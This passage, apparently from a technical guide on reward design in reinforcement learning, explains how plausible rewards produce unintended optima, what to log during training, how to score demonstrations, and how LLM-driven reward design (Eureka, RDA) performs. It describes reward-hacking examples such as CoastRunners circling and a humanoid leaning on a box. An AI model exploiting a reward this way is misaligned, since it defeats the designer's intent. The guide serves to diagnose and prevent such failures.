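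The main cause was that participants judged states one at a time. In all, 83 percent reasoned about how good each state was, while only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat, even though the rewards look sensible, with being fed and not thirsty ranked highest and being hungry and thirsty ranked lowest. The walk to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, about ten steps of eating earn 10, and the hungry, thirsty walk back loses 9, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step, or 0.17 if it is still thirsty a tenth of the time.

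Overfitting appeared here as well. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly loose, because the standard algorithm could differ from the one the participant had chosen, and the required difference was only about four steps per 200-step episode. Some differences were much larger, though, and one participant replaced a reward that led to about 138,000 non-hungry steps with one that led to about 1,000.

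Knox and colleagues think trial and error is appropriate when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent changes the designer's view of what counts as a good outcome. In either case, the designer should retrain with a layout, a discount factor and preferably an algorithm that were not used during tuning.

### What to record during training

The total return can hide what the agent is doing. In the running example with a 100-step limit, an undiscounted total of 20 could mean that the agent completed the hard task or that it did the easy subtask 20 times. Five other records make such cases easy to tell apart:

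- the total from each part of the reward, which PyTorch's guide also recommends tracking
- the length of each episode
- the number of times the agent earns each subtask reward in an episode
- the cause of each ending, such as success, failure, voluntary exit or time limit
- an outcome measure that the agent doesn't train on, such as the share of deliveries that arrive undamaged.

Episode length is hard to interpret without knowing why each episode ended, because episodes get shorter both when the agent succeeds faster and when it learns to quit. The outcome measure must also stay the same when the designer changes the reward, because otherwise the designer can't compare versions of the reward.

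When the designer uses shaping, Knox suggests plotting the return with and without the shaping rewards. If the shaped return rises while the unshaped return stays flat, the agent is getting better at earning shaping rewards but not at the task. Some failures don't show up in any of these numbers, so the designer should also watch recordings of both ordinary episodes and the best ones.

### Scoring a demonstration

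When the agent settles on the wrong behaviour, the designer needs to know whether the reward has the wrong optimum or the agent has failed to learn. On a task too large for value iteration, a demonstration of the intended behaviour can often show which. A person or a hand-written program does the task in the same environment, and the designer computes the demonstration's return with the reward, γ and rules for ending episodes used in training.

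If the demonstration has a lower return than the agent's behaviour, as in the running example at γ = 0.99, more training won't help. At γ = 0.97, a demonstration of the hard task has a return of 8.27 and the loop has a return of 7.96, so if the agent still loops, the problem is in its learning.

A clumsy demonstration can mislead the designer. At γ = 0.97, a demonstrator who takes 32 steps instead of 30 scores only 7.78, and the designer would wrongly blame the reward. A high score doesn't prove the reward is right either, because a degenerate policy that the agent hasn't found yet may score higher. The demonstrator's and the agent's returns should be measured from the same state, include any entropy or KL terms, and cover enough episodes to average out chance variation.

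If no demonstration is available, Knox and colleagues suggest editing a recording of the agent's behaviour just enough to remove the fault, then comparing the returns of the two versions. For the boat in CoastRunners, the edited version could leave the lagoon after one lap and finish the race. If its return is lower than the original's, the reward encourages the circling.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
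|---|---|---|
| Return rises while the outcome measure stays flat or falls | Wrong optimum | Score a demonstration with the training reward |
| The agent earns one subtask reward more and more often per episode | Reward loop | Add up all rewards over one full cycle |
| Episodes get shorter but successes don't increase | Quitting or failing costs less than continuing | Compare the return for the earliest exit with that for success |
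| The agent stands still until the time limit | Failure penalty too large for its current skill, or no reward found yet | Compute the failure rate at which trying equals idling |
| The agent does the easy parts and never the hard one | Hard reward too small or too distant, or never reached | Compute both returns at the training γ, then check whether the agent has ever received the hard reward |
| Behaviour changes just before the time limit | The agent treats the limit as a real ending | Run the finished policy with a longer limit |
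| Learning fails after a change in the size of all rewards | Poor scaling | Divide every reward by the same constant and retrain |
| Results collapse with a new layout, γ or algorithm | Overfitted reward, or a new best policy | Recompute the returns for the new setting |

A coding error can also produce most of these symptoms. PyTorch's guide recommends first running the algorithm on small problems with known best returns. The two early-termination tasks in DERAIL are useful for finding a bias towards long or short episodes.

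### Letting a model inspect the agent

Language models can now do part of this work. Eureka, a method from 2023, has a language model write several reward functions as code, trains an agent on each, and has the model revise the best one. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that Eureka bases its revisions on numbers such as success rates and the average of each reward component. These numbers may look fine even if a robot throws a package to its destination instead of pushing it.

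The Reward Design Agent (RDA) also inspects the trained agent's behaviour. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes four or eight candidate rewards. After an agent has trained on each candidate, GPT-5 receives images from three recorded episodes, along with the reward components at each step. It scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives a written reason for each score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, revises the subtasks and the code, and repeats the process for five rounds.

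In one run, a simulated humanoid had to push a box with its hands but leaned on it with its torso instead. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and reported weak contact. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing without both hands earned almost no reward.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own rewards on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and 4 tasks for a humanoid. They measured success with each benchmark's own test of whether the robot reached the goal. To measure alignment, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate how well videos matched the instruction.

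| Reward | Arm: alignment | Arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, with partial rewards | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

RDA followed instructions much better than Eureka on the humanoid tasks but reached the goal less often. When the researchers added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, inspecting the recordings helped most, raising alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

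The comparison with human-written rewards is less fair. RDA and Eureka could select from 20 or 40 candidates, all tested with the same learning algorithm, while the human-written rewards stayed fixed. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that this selection alone could give the automated methods an advantage. The search also takes 240 to 360 GPU hours for each humanoid task.

The alignment ratings also need caution. Lee and colleagues describe them as scores from 1 to 5 divided by 5, so no average could be below 0.2, yet two reported values are 0.16 and 0.07. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. Like GPT-5, GPT-4.1 judges from images, so it may overlook the same things.

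GPT-5 could miss several kinds of failure. It receives 20 images per query, and a humanoid episode can last 500 steps, so evenly spaced images would be about 25 steps apart and could miss a brief kick. Three episodes are also too few to catch rare failures, since one that occurs in 5 percent of episodes will be absent from all three about 86 percent of the time. GPT-5 is also prompted to use the reward values as evidence of success, so an error in a reward component can distort its assessment of that component.

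Looking at behaviour also doesn't replace calculating returns. One reward that RDA wrote for the package task gives 8 for success and up to 1.1 per step for good posture, hand contact and progress. A robot that stands correctly behind the box just short of the target would receive about 0.95 per step. At the training discount of γ = 0.98, standing there indefinitely returns about 48, while completing the task returns about 9 if success ends the episode. If the episode continues and the code gives the 8 at every step, success returns far more.

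In a recorded episode from a different candidate reward, the box came to rest near the target, and the robot stayed pressed against the box until the time limit without succeeding. GPT-5 attributed the failure to imprecise placement, which may be correct. Comparing the returns for stopping short and for finishing would have shown whether the reward favored placing the box more precisely.
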